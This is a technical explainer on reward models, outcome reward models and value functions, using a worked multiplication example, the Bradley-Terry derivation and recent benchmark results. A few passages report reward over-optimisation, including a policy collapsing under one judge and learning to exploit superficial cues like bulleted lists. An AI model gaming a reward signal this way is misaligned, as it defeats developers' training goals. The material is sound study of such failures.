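# Reward models, value functions and process reward models: what each predicts and how each is used

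## What is being scored: policies, rewards and three sample solutions

Developers of large language models often train a second network to score what the language model writes. A preference reward model predicts which of two whole answers a rater would choose. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is correct. A value function predicts the average reward a particular language model will collect if it continues from an unfinished answer. A process reward model predicts either whether a single reasoning step is correct or whether it makes success likely. Developers use these scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and to choose among several answers to the same question.

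The four are easy to confuse because engineers build them in nearly the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer, called the head, that turns the model's internal state into a score. The four differ in the labels in their training data and in the quantity that the score estimates, neither of which is visible in the architecture.

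Papers also use the names of these models inconsistently. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls any model that scores a complete response an outcome reward model, whether the score represents correctness or human preference, so the term includes preference reward models. For single steps, *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature often blurs reward models and value models. It uses "reward model" only for models of a step's immediate reward, and "value model" for models of the step's contribution to eventual success. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024), however, builds its process reward model around that contribution. The term "process reward model" alone therefore does not tell a reader which quantity the model estimates. Defining the possible quantities precisely requires some vocabulary from reinforcement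 learning.

### Policies, prefixes and steps

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which Lambert defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far.

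An action can be a single token or the entire answer, depending on how we define it. Lambert reports that many implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences) treat the entire answer as one action. For worked solutions, the convenient unit is a step, usually a line or a paragraph. The probability of a step under the policy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

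Text is simpler than robotics or most games in one respect, because the next state is always the old prefix with the policy's new step added. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* therefore models reasoning as a deterministic decision process with steps as actions. All the randomness comes from the policy's sampling.

### Three solutions to one problem

Suppose the prompt is "compute 18 × 25". The correct answer is 450. The table shows three solutions a policy might write and, at each unfinished stage, the probability that the policy will go on to answer 450. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

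| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 18 × 100 / 4 | 20 × 25 − 2 × 25 | 18 × 20 + 18 × 5 |
| Probability that the policy begins this way | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of success after the first step | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Second step | 1800 / 4 | 500 − 40 | 360 + 90 |
| Chance of success after the second step | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Final answer | 450 | 450 | 440 |

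Solution A is correct throughout. Solution B correctly rewrites 18 as 20 − 2 but then makes two errors: it gives 2 × 25 as 40 instead of 50, and 500 − 40 as 450 instead of 460. The errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. Solution C splits the product correctly and gets both parts right, but the last addition is wrong.

The chances of success measure how often the policy reaches the right answer from each prefix, so the outcome of a single solution can differ from what they suggest. From 360 + 90, the policy finds the right sum nine times in ten, but solution C gets it wrong. From 500 − 40, the policy usually fails, but solution B reaches the right answer.

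One can estimate such a chance by sampling rollouts, which are continuations that the policy writes from a given prefix to the end of the answer. Of a hundred rollouts from the prefix that ends in 500 − 40, about ten should finish at 450. Lambert uses "rollout" for one prompt with one complete answer, the special case where the prefix is just the prompt.

### Rewards and values

A finished answer receives an outcome reward, a single number that here is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Solutions A and B earn 1, and solution C earns 0. The return from any point is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. Much of reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. Lambert explains that RLHF for language models normally leaves the factor at 1, because the thing to be improved is the completion as a whole. Since no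 reward arrives before the last step, the return from every prefix of a solution equals its final reward. (RLHF systems often also deduct a penalty when the policy drifts away from its starting point. The example leaves this out.)

The value of a prefix, V(s), is the expected return when a named policy continues from it. With rewards of 0 and 1 an expected return is simply a probability of success, so the chances in the table are values. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after the policy takes step a from prefix s and then continues as usual. Because a step leads to one definite new prefix, which we can call s′, the two quantities have a simple relation:

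Q(s, a) = r + V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, which is zero for every step except the last. The action value of solution A's first step is therefore 0.80, the value of the prefix it produces.

In the other direction, the value of a prefix is the average of the action values of the possible next steps, weighted by how often the policy takes each. At the prompt this gives

V(prompt) = 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.65

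so the policy has a 65% chance of success before it has written anything.

The advantage of a step is its action value minus the value of the prefix before it, Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better the step is than the policy's average move from the same place. The three opening steps have advantages of +0.15, −0.15 and −0.05. Weighted by the policy's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, they sum to zero, as they do for any policy. All three openings are mathematically valid, but two have negative advantages because the advantage depends on how well the policy does after a step, not on whether the step is valid. After writing 20 × 25 − 2 × 25, for example, this policy does worse than its own average.

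Later sections depend on the distinction between rewards and values. A reward expresses what the developers want, while a value is the reward a particular policy is expected to get. If further training changes only how the policy opens its solutions, so that it begins like solution A with probability 0.8 and like B or C with probability 0.1 each, the value of the prompt rises to 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.75, but the rewards of the three finished solutions are still 1, 1 and 0.

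The distinction affects training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that runs both a reward model and a critic, a network that estimates the policy's value function. Developers freeze the reward model, which gives the policy a fixed objective, but they retrain the critic after every batch of samples because the returns it predicts shift as the policy changes.

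### How a score acts on the policy

Reinforcement learning makes small changes to the policy's parameters, θ, so as to raise its expected return, J(θ). The policy gradient gives the direction of the change:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters, gives to step aₜ at prefix sₜ. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that step more likely. The factor Ψₜ is a number that rates the step. The update makes the step more likely if Ψₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of Ψₜ scales the change. The sum, Σₜ, runs over the steps of one solution. E is the average over the solutions that the policy generates, which training approximates with a batch of samples.

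Scores enter through Ψₜ, which can be the total reward of the solution, the return from step t onwards, that return minus a baseline, the action value or the advantage. A baseline depends only on the prefix, and subtracting it makes the update less noisy without changing it on average. If the action values and advantages are exact, all these choices give the same gradient on average, but some need far more samples to estimate it accurately. According to Lambert, the advantage has the lowest variance in theory, provided it can be computed accurately. In practice a critic has to estimate it, often through generalised advantage estimation, which combines the critic's predictions over several steps.

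The three solutions show where the noise comes from. If Ψₜ is the total reward, every step of solutions A and B gets a weight of 1, including both errors in B. Every step of solution C gets a weight of 0, though the first two are sound. The formula still works on average. Over many samples, the line 500 − 40 leads to a reward only one time in ten and the line 360 + 90 nine times in ten, so training comes to favor the correct additions. But a single sample gives very little information about which of its steps deserved credit, and much of the interest in values and step scores comes from the hope of extracting more.

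A score can also be useful without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to the same prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If the example's policy generated three independent samples and the score were a perfect check of the final answer, the selected answer would be correct with probability 1 − 0.35³, or about 0.96, compared with 0.65 for a single sample. A learned score is never a perfect check, so the real gain is smaller. A perfect check of the final answer would still give solutions A and B the same score, since both end at 450.

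### Three tests for any score

A value depends on the policy that will finish the solution, so it can change when a stronger policy replaces the current one. The correctness of 450 and the error in 500 − 40 are the same whichever policy is solving the problem. A score that stays accurate when the policy changes must therefore estimate something other than a value. This test applies to the quantity a model estimates, because a frozen network returns the same number for the same text whichever policy is in use. A stronger policy can have a lower value from some prefixes. For example, a policy that never makes arithmetic mistakes but never rereads its work has a success probability of 1 from 20 × 25 − 2 × 25, up from 0.50. From 500 − 40, its probability falls from 0.10 to 0, because it will compute 460 without noticing the earlier error. A policy that rereads its work and corrects mistakes might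 succeed from both prefixes.

The network returns a score for any prefix of an answer, but that doesn't show the score is informative. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary preference reward models from seven base models and measured how often they scored the better answer of a pair higher. Their accuracy was between 84% and 94% on complete answers, but between 48% and 60% when they had only the first half of each answer, where chance would give 50%. The largest model's accuracy on first halves rose from 60% to 89% when Nikulkov added training terms that pull the score at each token towards the later scores in the same answer, so the first halves did contain usable information. Ordinary training had not taught the models to use it because that training uses only the score at the last token.

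A score on a prefix can measure the quality of the prefix itself or the final reward expected from it. Nikulkov points out that the expected final reward depends on the policy that will write the rest as well as on the prefix, and that it does not measure the prefix's intrinsic quality. For example, the line 20 × 25 − 2 × 25 at the start of Solution B contains no error, but its expected final reward is only 0.50.

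Solution B reaches the right answer even though two of its three steps are false. Its outcome reward is 1, and its value just before the final line was 0.10. All of these descriptions are accurate. Whether a high score for solution B is a fault depends on the use. Someone who only needs the product of 18 and 25 can accept it, but someone who wants to train a policy on sound reasoning has reason to reject it.

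## Preference reward models: which answer would a rater choose?

A preference reward model learns from raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained such models on people's choices between short clips of video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model. Bradley and Terry published the underlying statistical model in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons.

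### From choices to scores

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, begins the derivation by assuming that each answer i has a positive strength pᵢ. A judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the score can be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) then gives

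P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1.

Suppose raters like how solution B sets out its working and do not check the arithmetic. A model fitted to their choices might score solution A at 1.2, B at 2.0 and C at 0.7. B leads A by 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will choose B over A 69% of the time. A leads C by 0.5, so the predicted rate for A over C is 62%.

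These two predictions determine the third. The odds are 2.23 to 1 for B over A and 1.65 to 1 for A over C, which multiply to 3.67 to 1 for B over C, or 79%. A Bradley-Terry model therefore cannot represent raters who mostly prefer B to A, A to C and C to B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the model, along with its lack of ties. The model predicts an even split of choices when two answers have equal scores, but it has no outcome in which a rater calls them equally good.

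Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For one pair, this means minimising

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picks B over A and 1.17 if the rater picks A. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is 0.31 when the rater picks B and 0.69 when the rater picks A, so the less expected choice has more than twice the effect. If raters choose B 69% of the time, the changes cancel out on average and the gap stays at 0.8.

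The head of the network that produces the scores is a single linear layer that computes each score from the internal state at the last token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), such networks range from about 350 million parameters to 70 billion. During training, both answers of a pair are run through the network. Afterwards it can score any single answer in one pass, so it is easy to forget that the network learned to score from comparisons.

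### A score with no natural zero

Adding 10 to all three scores gives A 11.2, B 12.0 and C 10.7, but doesn't change the gaps between them, the predictions or the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. If a scoring function r(x, y) fits the data for prompts x and answers y, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits equally well for any function c of the prompt.

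A score of zero therefore has no special meaning. Subtracting 2 from every score leaves B at 0 and A at −0.8 without changing the model's prediction about them. The score is also not the probability that an answer is good, although Lambert loosely describes it that way in his introduction. His derivation yields a probability only for a choice between two answers. Applying σ to B's original score of 2 gives 0.88, which is the probability that a rater would choose B over a hypothetical answer scored at zero, and the position of zero is arbitrary.

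Scores for different prompts need not be comparable either. If an essay on another prompt scores 3.1, that does not mean it is better than solution B, since no rater compared the two. The loss does not determine the offset that a trained network adds to all scores for a given prompt, though that offset may happen to track something useful.

The offset cancels in best-of-N selection, which compares answers to one prompt, and in a policy update that subtracts the average score of several answers to the same prompt. But if a developer discards every example with a score below 1, whatever the prompt, the offset affects which examples are kept.

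The size of the gap between two scores, by contrast, is meaningful. Doubling all three scores would raise the predicted chance that a rater prefers B to A from 69% to 83%, and such predictions can be checked against real choices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested them on sets of four answers, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. An answer's probability of being chosen first is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. For the three solutions, this gives B a 58% chance, A 26% and C 16%. In the paper's tests, reward models whose probabilities matched the observed frequencies well also tended to be accurate, though the two measures did not rank the models identically.

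### Labels, disagreement and bias

The training labels are pairs of answers with one marked as chosen, or rankings that developers split into pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs are highly correlated, and that the model overfits if developers shuffle them into the data as though they were independent. The InstructGPT team therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses. Most developers discard the strength of a preference. Meta used it for Llama 2, requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the rater preferred one more strongly, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

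The rater can be a person, a language model prompted to choose, or an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer.

Human raters often disagree, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on roughly three comparisons in four. If 69% of raters would choose B over A, two raters drawn at random agree only 57% of the time, and even a perfect model of the group predicts an individual's choice only 69% of the time. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on PPE-Preference, a collection of human choices. Every judge, including recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, matched the human choice between 60% and 70% of the time. Low agreement among raters may partly explain these results, but the figures do not separate the raters' inconsistency from the judges' errors.

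Raters' choices can follow patterns that have little to do with quality. If raters tend to pick longer or more elaborately formatted answers, the model learns to reward length and formatting. RM-Bench is designed to expose this, and in its hard pairs the worse answer has the more impressive style. In results collected by *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork picked the better answer in 88.9% of easy pairs but only 42.1% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A 9-billion-parameter model trained for the study on Skywork's public preference data scored almost the same, with 87.6% and 42.4%. Better data can remove most of the effect. A later 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 97.0% on easy pairs and 86.5% on hard ones, and a version trained on 40 million pairs reached 93.5% on the hard ones.

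This kind of bias is a defect if developers want the score to measure quality, but a high score for a well-presented wrong answer can still accurately predict which answer raters would choose.

### The three tests applied

A rater compares finished texts, so the rater's choice does not depend on which policy would continue them. What a preference reward model estimates therefore stays the same when the policy changes. Its estimates may become less accurate, however, because a new policy can write answers unlike any in the training pairs.

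The training data don't determine the score of an unfinished answer. The loss uses only the score at the last token, so two networks that give every training answer the same final score have the same loss, however much their scores at earlier tokens differ. This is why Nikulkov's ordinary reward models did so poorly on half-finished answers. Nikulkov also plotted the score at each token of a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's scores were noisy throughout, while the scores of the model trained with his extra terms fell sharply at the wrong number.

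The score of a prefix therefore measures neither the prefix's own quality nor the final reward to expect from it. A developer could make it measure the prefix's quality by asking raters to compare unfinished answers. Nikulkov's extra terms bring it closer to the expected final reward for answers completed by the same mixture of sources that produced the training answers.

Of the finished solutions, the model in the example scores B highest and A second, even though B contains two false steps and A contains none. It also predicts that raters will choose C, whose answer is wrong, over A in 38% of comparisons. Raters who checked the sums would produce different labels, and a model trained on those labels would give different scores.

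### Correctness pairs and prompted judges

Developers sometimes use answer keys to build preference pairs, marking a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert attributes much of the confusion about outcome reward models to this practice. He classes the resulting model as Bradley-Terry because the loss still compares two whole answers. For the three solutions, the answer key yields two pairs, A over C and B over C. This trains the model to score A and B above C, but it doesn't compare A with B or set a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. Given several wrong answers to a new problem, the model will rank one of them first without indicating that all of them are wrong.

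The other difficult case is a language model prompted to act as a judge, often called a generative reward model. It writes text, usually including reasons, and a program extracts the verdict. What the verdict means depends on the question in the prompt, not on the architecture. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt in which the judge sees two answers and must choose the one that better follows the user's instructions or declare a tie. A judge with that prompt predicts preferences. Because it considers both answers together, it does not have to give each a fixed score, so unlike a Bradley-Terry model, it can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

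*OSReward* (2026) instead asked judges for a binary verdict on each record of an AI system operating a computer. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. If the verdict is about whether the task succeeded, it estimates the outcome and belongs with outcome reward models, even when the same language model would act as a preference judge under another prompt.

A judge can also grade a single answer. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this pointwise grading from pairwise comparison and describes a third method, in which the judge checks an answer against a list of criteria and a rule combines the results into a grade. A grade out of 10 has a fixed scale, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, but what it measures depends on the criteria. For example, grades for helpfulness and tone are used in place of a rater's preference, while a checklist whose only item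 is "the final answer equals 450" tests correctness.

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

The most informative public test of these models is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one acceptable answer and three unacceptable ones, and the model has to give the acceptable answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the differences among the right answers small compared with the gap between right and wrong answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

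The table compares the highest-scoring model in the study, a Skywork reward model that outputs a single score, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
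| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Most of the domains have labels that can be checked without relying on taste. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a given letter, and the team verified every mathematics item by hand. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model trained on preferences also ranks acceptable answers above unacceptable ones, rather than whether it predicts a typical rater's choices.

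A year later, the top scores had changed little. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues again listed the Skywork model at 84.1. Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model from Alibaba, scored 81.1 as a plain judge and 85.0 in Chen and colleagues' system, which lets the judge look up criteria and run checks before deciding. The larger Qwen3.5-122B scored only 79.0 as a plain judge. The commercial judges in their comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 65, but both date from 2024, so their scores don't indicate how well the strongest current models would do. Lai and colleagues report figures above 90 for several newer commercial models, but these aren't comparable because they split the benchmark into pairs, where guessing already gives 50%.

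Reward models that output a single score can have high benchmark averages and still be weak at judging whether answers follow instructions. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork model averaged 90.3 on three general benchmarks, while the study's own judge, which applies learned criteria, averaged 87.2. On RewardBench 2's precise instructions, however, the Skywork model scored 64.1 and the judge 81.9. The gap is wider on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks answers by how well they follow instructions. In the results that Chen and colleagues compiled, the rankings of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had an average correlation of 0.13 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.51 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). A judge can consider each instruction in turn as it writes, which may explain part of the difference.

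### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness in training?

Developers use reward models to improve a policy, but a more accurate reward model does not reliably produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models at the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still called the relationship "poorly understood".

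A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 is strongly correlated with how well it performs in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used one policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. This is unsurprising, since choosing one answer from 16 closely resembles the RewardBench 2 task of choosing one from four.

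When the same team used 17 reward models to train that policy with PPO, benchmark scores distinguished only the weak reward models from the rest. Reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. These policies performed about as well as one trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Some reward models with high benchmark scores gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with a leading reward model's recipe instead of downloading that reward model.

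Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a reason why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a policy will improve. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, and the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, although some errors affect reinforcement learning more than others. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt average 1.5 on the reward model. If an answer scores 0.7 but deserves 1.0, training makes it less likely either way, because both scores are below the average. But an answer that wrongly scores 2.0 becomes more likely. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes have hardly any effect.

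Some errors in a reward model even help the policy improve. If the policy produces a mediocre answer much more often than an excellent one, an accurate reward can make it favour the mediocre answer for a long time, and scoring that answer too low prevents this. Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. They also devised a measure of accuracy that ignores errors on answers below the policy's average. In their experiments, it usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but still weakly. The "true" quality of an answer in these experiments came from another reward model, although a GPT judge gave similar results.

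Two judges with similar benchmark accuracy can produce very different policies when used as rewards. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The collapse is an example of over-optimisation, which the section on reinforcement learning covers along with the KL penalty used against it.

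Lai and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in the judges' stated reasons. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, RRM-32B gave reasons that did not match the reference explanation for 37% of its correct choices, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. One example of a mismatch is praising a bulleted list when the real difference was empathy. A judge that is right for the wrong reasons is easy to exploit, because a policy can learn to produce bulleted lists without becoming more empathetic. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence about the collapse comes from only one pair of judges, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

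A reward model with very low accuracy can make the policy worse. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two responses people would prefer when private information was at stake. Without special training, the models were right 43% to 52% of the time, and using one as the reward left the policy worse than it started. Training these judges raised their accuracy by 29 to 34 percentage points. An untrained judge became the strongest source of reward in the study when it could read human annotations for each prompt, which suggests that its errors had come more from missing information about what people objected to than from an inability to compare answers.

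## Outcome reward models: is the final answer correct?

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on answers that a person or a program has marked correct or incorrect. Each answer is marked separately, so the training data don't need pairs. The ORM's score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so it has a fixed scale, unlike a preference score. ORMs therefore suit problems with a definite answer, such as 18 × 25, but don't help in choosing between two poems.

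### The first verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the design in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), along with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the written solutions to 7,500 training problems, stopping after two passes because further training made its solutions too similar. This generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they marked a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They trained a second copy of the model, the verifier, on these 750,000 marked solutions. For each test problem, they used the verifier for best-of-N selection among 100 new solutions.

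With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier solved slightly more test problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size, although the small model needed 100 attempts per problem and the large one needed one. With few training problems the verifier did not help, probably because it memorised the correct answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions generated, up to about 400 per problem, then fell. The team attributes the fall to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

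A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The team suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than checking the solutions thoroughly.

Cobbe and colleagues trained some verifiers to make one prediction for the whole solution and others to make a new prediction after every token. Predicting after every token is harder, and those verifiers learned more slowly at first, but they ended up more accurate, while the single-prediction verifiers soon overfitted. The team thinks the extra predictions push the model to judge the reasoning throughout the solution. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the single-prediction verifiers to a similar level. Both designs remain in use. *ToolComp* (2025), for example, trains its ORM to make one prediction at a special token placed after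 the answer.

### One label for every token

In the per-token design, every token of a solution carries the label of the whole solution. If r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and pₜ is the model's output after token t, the binary cross-entropy loss for one solution is

loss = −Σₜ [ r log pₜ + (1 − r) log(1 − pₜ) ]

Training raises every pₜ for a correct solution, where only the first term applies, and lowers every pₜ for an incorrect one, where only the second applies. Solution B ends at the correct answer, 450, so even the tokens in its false line, 500 − 40, are labeled 1. Solution C ends at the wrong answer, 440, so even the tokens in its two correct lines are labeled 0.

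*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained its ORM on these labels and scored each finished solution using only the output at the last token. Cobbe and colleagues minimised the squared error between output and label, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

### What the score of an unfinished answer means

Labelling the tokens of a sound line 0 looks like a mistake, but the same line also appears in other samples, some of which end correctly. Suppose that n sampled solutions begin with the prefix x and that k of them end at the right answer. The model reads only the text so far, so it must return the same number p for x in all n cases. Together they add this to the loss:

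−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is −k/p + (n − k)/(1 − p). It equals zero when p = k/n, and this is the minimum because the original expression is convex. So the best output at a prefix is the share of sampled solutions starting with that prefix that reached a correct final answer.

If one policy generated all the samples, the n solutions are rollouts from x. As n grows, k/n approaches the probability that the policy succeeds from x. This probability is the policy's value V(x) under an outcome reward of 0 or 1. In a thousand samples from the example policy, about 300 begin with 20 × 25 − 2 × 25 and about 150 of those reach 450, so the ORM should learn to predict 0.50 for that prefix, the same chance of success as in the first section.

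For a complete solution, the same formula gives 0 or 1, because every copy of that solution has the same final answer. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved the result for squared error, which is minimized by the same prediction. They concluded that the same outcome-trained model estimates a value before the answer is visible and a reward afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues had already remarked that their per-token verifier "can be viewed as a token-level value function".

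More recent systems use such models both to guide search and to rank finished answers. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) labelled every token of 2.5 million reasoning traces with its trace's final outcome and called the classifier trained on them a value model. *KARL* (2026) trained one small network with a per-token cross-entropy loss, then used it to choose between partial answers during search and as an outcome reward model to rank the finished ones.

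The proof assumes an ideal fit to plentiful data. Long prefixes almost never repeat, and when a prefix occurs in only one sample, k/n is 0 or 1. A network that memorised its training data would output that 0 or 1. A network forecasts well only to the extent that it gives similar prefixes similar scores.

The result also requires every token to have the same weight in the loss. Lambert writes the loss as an average over the tokens of each solution, which gives each token of a short solution more weight. If a prefix leads once to a correct solution of 10 tokens and once to an incorrect solution of 30 tokens, the output that minimizes the loss is 0.75 instead of 0.50. His sample code averages over all the answer tokens in a batch, which largely avoids the problem.

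### Correct tokens or expected success?

Lambert distinguishes ORMs from value functions differently. He supposes that every correct token earns a reward of 1. In his view, an ORM learns this reward, while a value function learns the sum of the rewards still to come. The table applies his definition to the three lines of each solution and compares the results with the labels ORMs actually receive.

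| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the line correct? | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Correct lines from here to the end | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| ORM label | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Return if only the final answer earns a reward | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Lambert's premise fails because an ORM's labels do not record whether each token is correct. For solutions B and C, the first and third rows differ. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) formally states the usual outcome reward, under which the remaining rewards sum to the outcome, so an ORM and a value function have the same training target. Elsewhere in the chapter, Lambert describes an ORM as predicting how likely the answer is to end up correct, which agrees with the proof.

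He also points to two practical differences, and both are real. Developers normally train an ORM once, on a fixed set of labelled answers, whereas they keep retraining a critic on the current policy's samples. If the example policy learns to open like solution A more often, the value of the prompt rises from 0.65 to 0.75, but the old ORM still predicts 0.65. This is a difference in training routine, and developers can mix the two routines. For example, *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) fits what it calls a value model to outcomes, then keeps it fixed while the policy changes.

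Developers also use ORMs and critics differently. They mostly use an ORM's last output, to rank or filter finished answers. They use a critic's intermediate outputs as baselines for computing advantages. A value function can also predict rewards other than correctness, such as a preference score minus a penalty, in which case its output isn't a probability.

### How rebalancing shifts the forecast

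When most sampled answers are wrong, a developer may discard some of them so that the classifier sees equal numbers of both kinds. This changes what the output means. Suppose that the developer keeps every correct sample and a random fraction β of the incorrect ones. A prefix with a true success rate p then appears in the remaining data with the success rate

p′ = p / (p + β(1 − p))

If 10% of all samples succeed, there are nine failures for every success, so β must be 1/9 to make the numbers equal. This multiplies the odds of success by nine at every prefix. A true chance of 0.1 becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, and a true chance of 0.5 becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.056) = 0.9.

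Rebalancing does not change the order of the scores, because p′ always rises with p. Choosing the highest score therefore gives the same result as before, at least for a perfectly fitted model. But rebalancing does change the differences between scores, and advantages depend on those differences. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 has a true advantage of 0.30, but the rebalanced model scores the two states 0.90 and 0.97, which gives an advantage of 0.07. A step from 0.01 to 0.10 has a true advantage of 0.09, but the rebalanced model gives 0.42.

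A developer who knows β can reverse the shift:

p = βp′ / (1 − p′ + βp′)

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives this formula, crediting it to 2015 work by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, and says that it does not correct any other errors in the model. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) adds that the formula is exact only if discarding examples leaves the mix within each class unchanged, as random discarding does. In that paper's experiments, the formula failed for a method that balances the classes by creating artificial minority examples.

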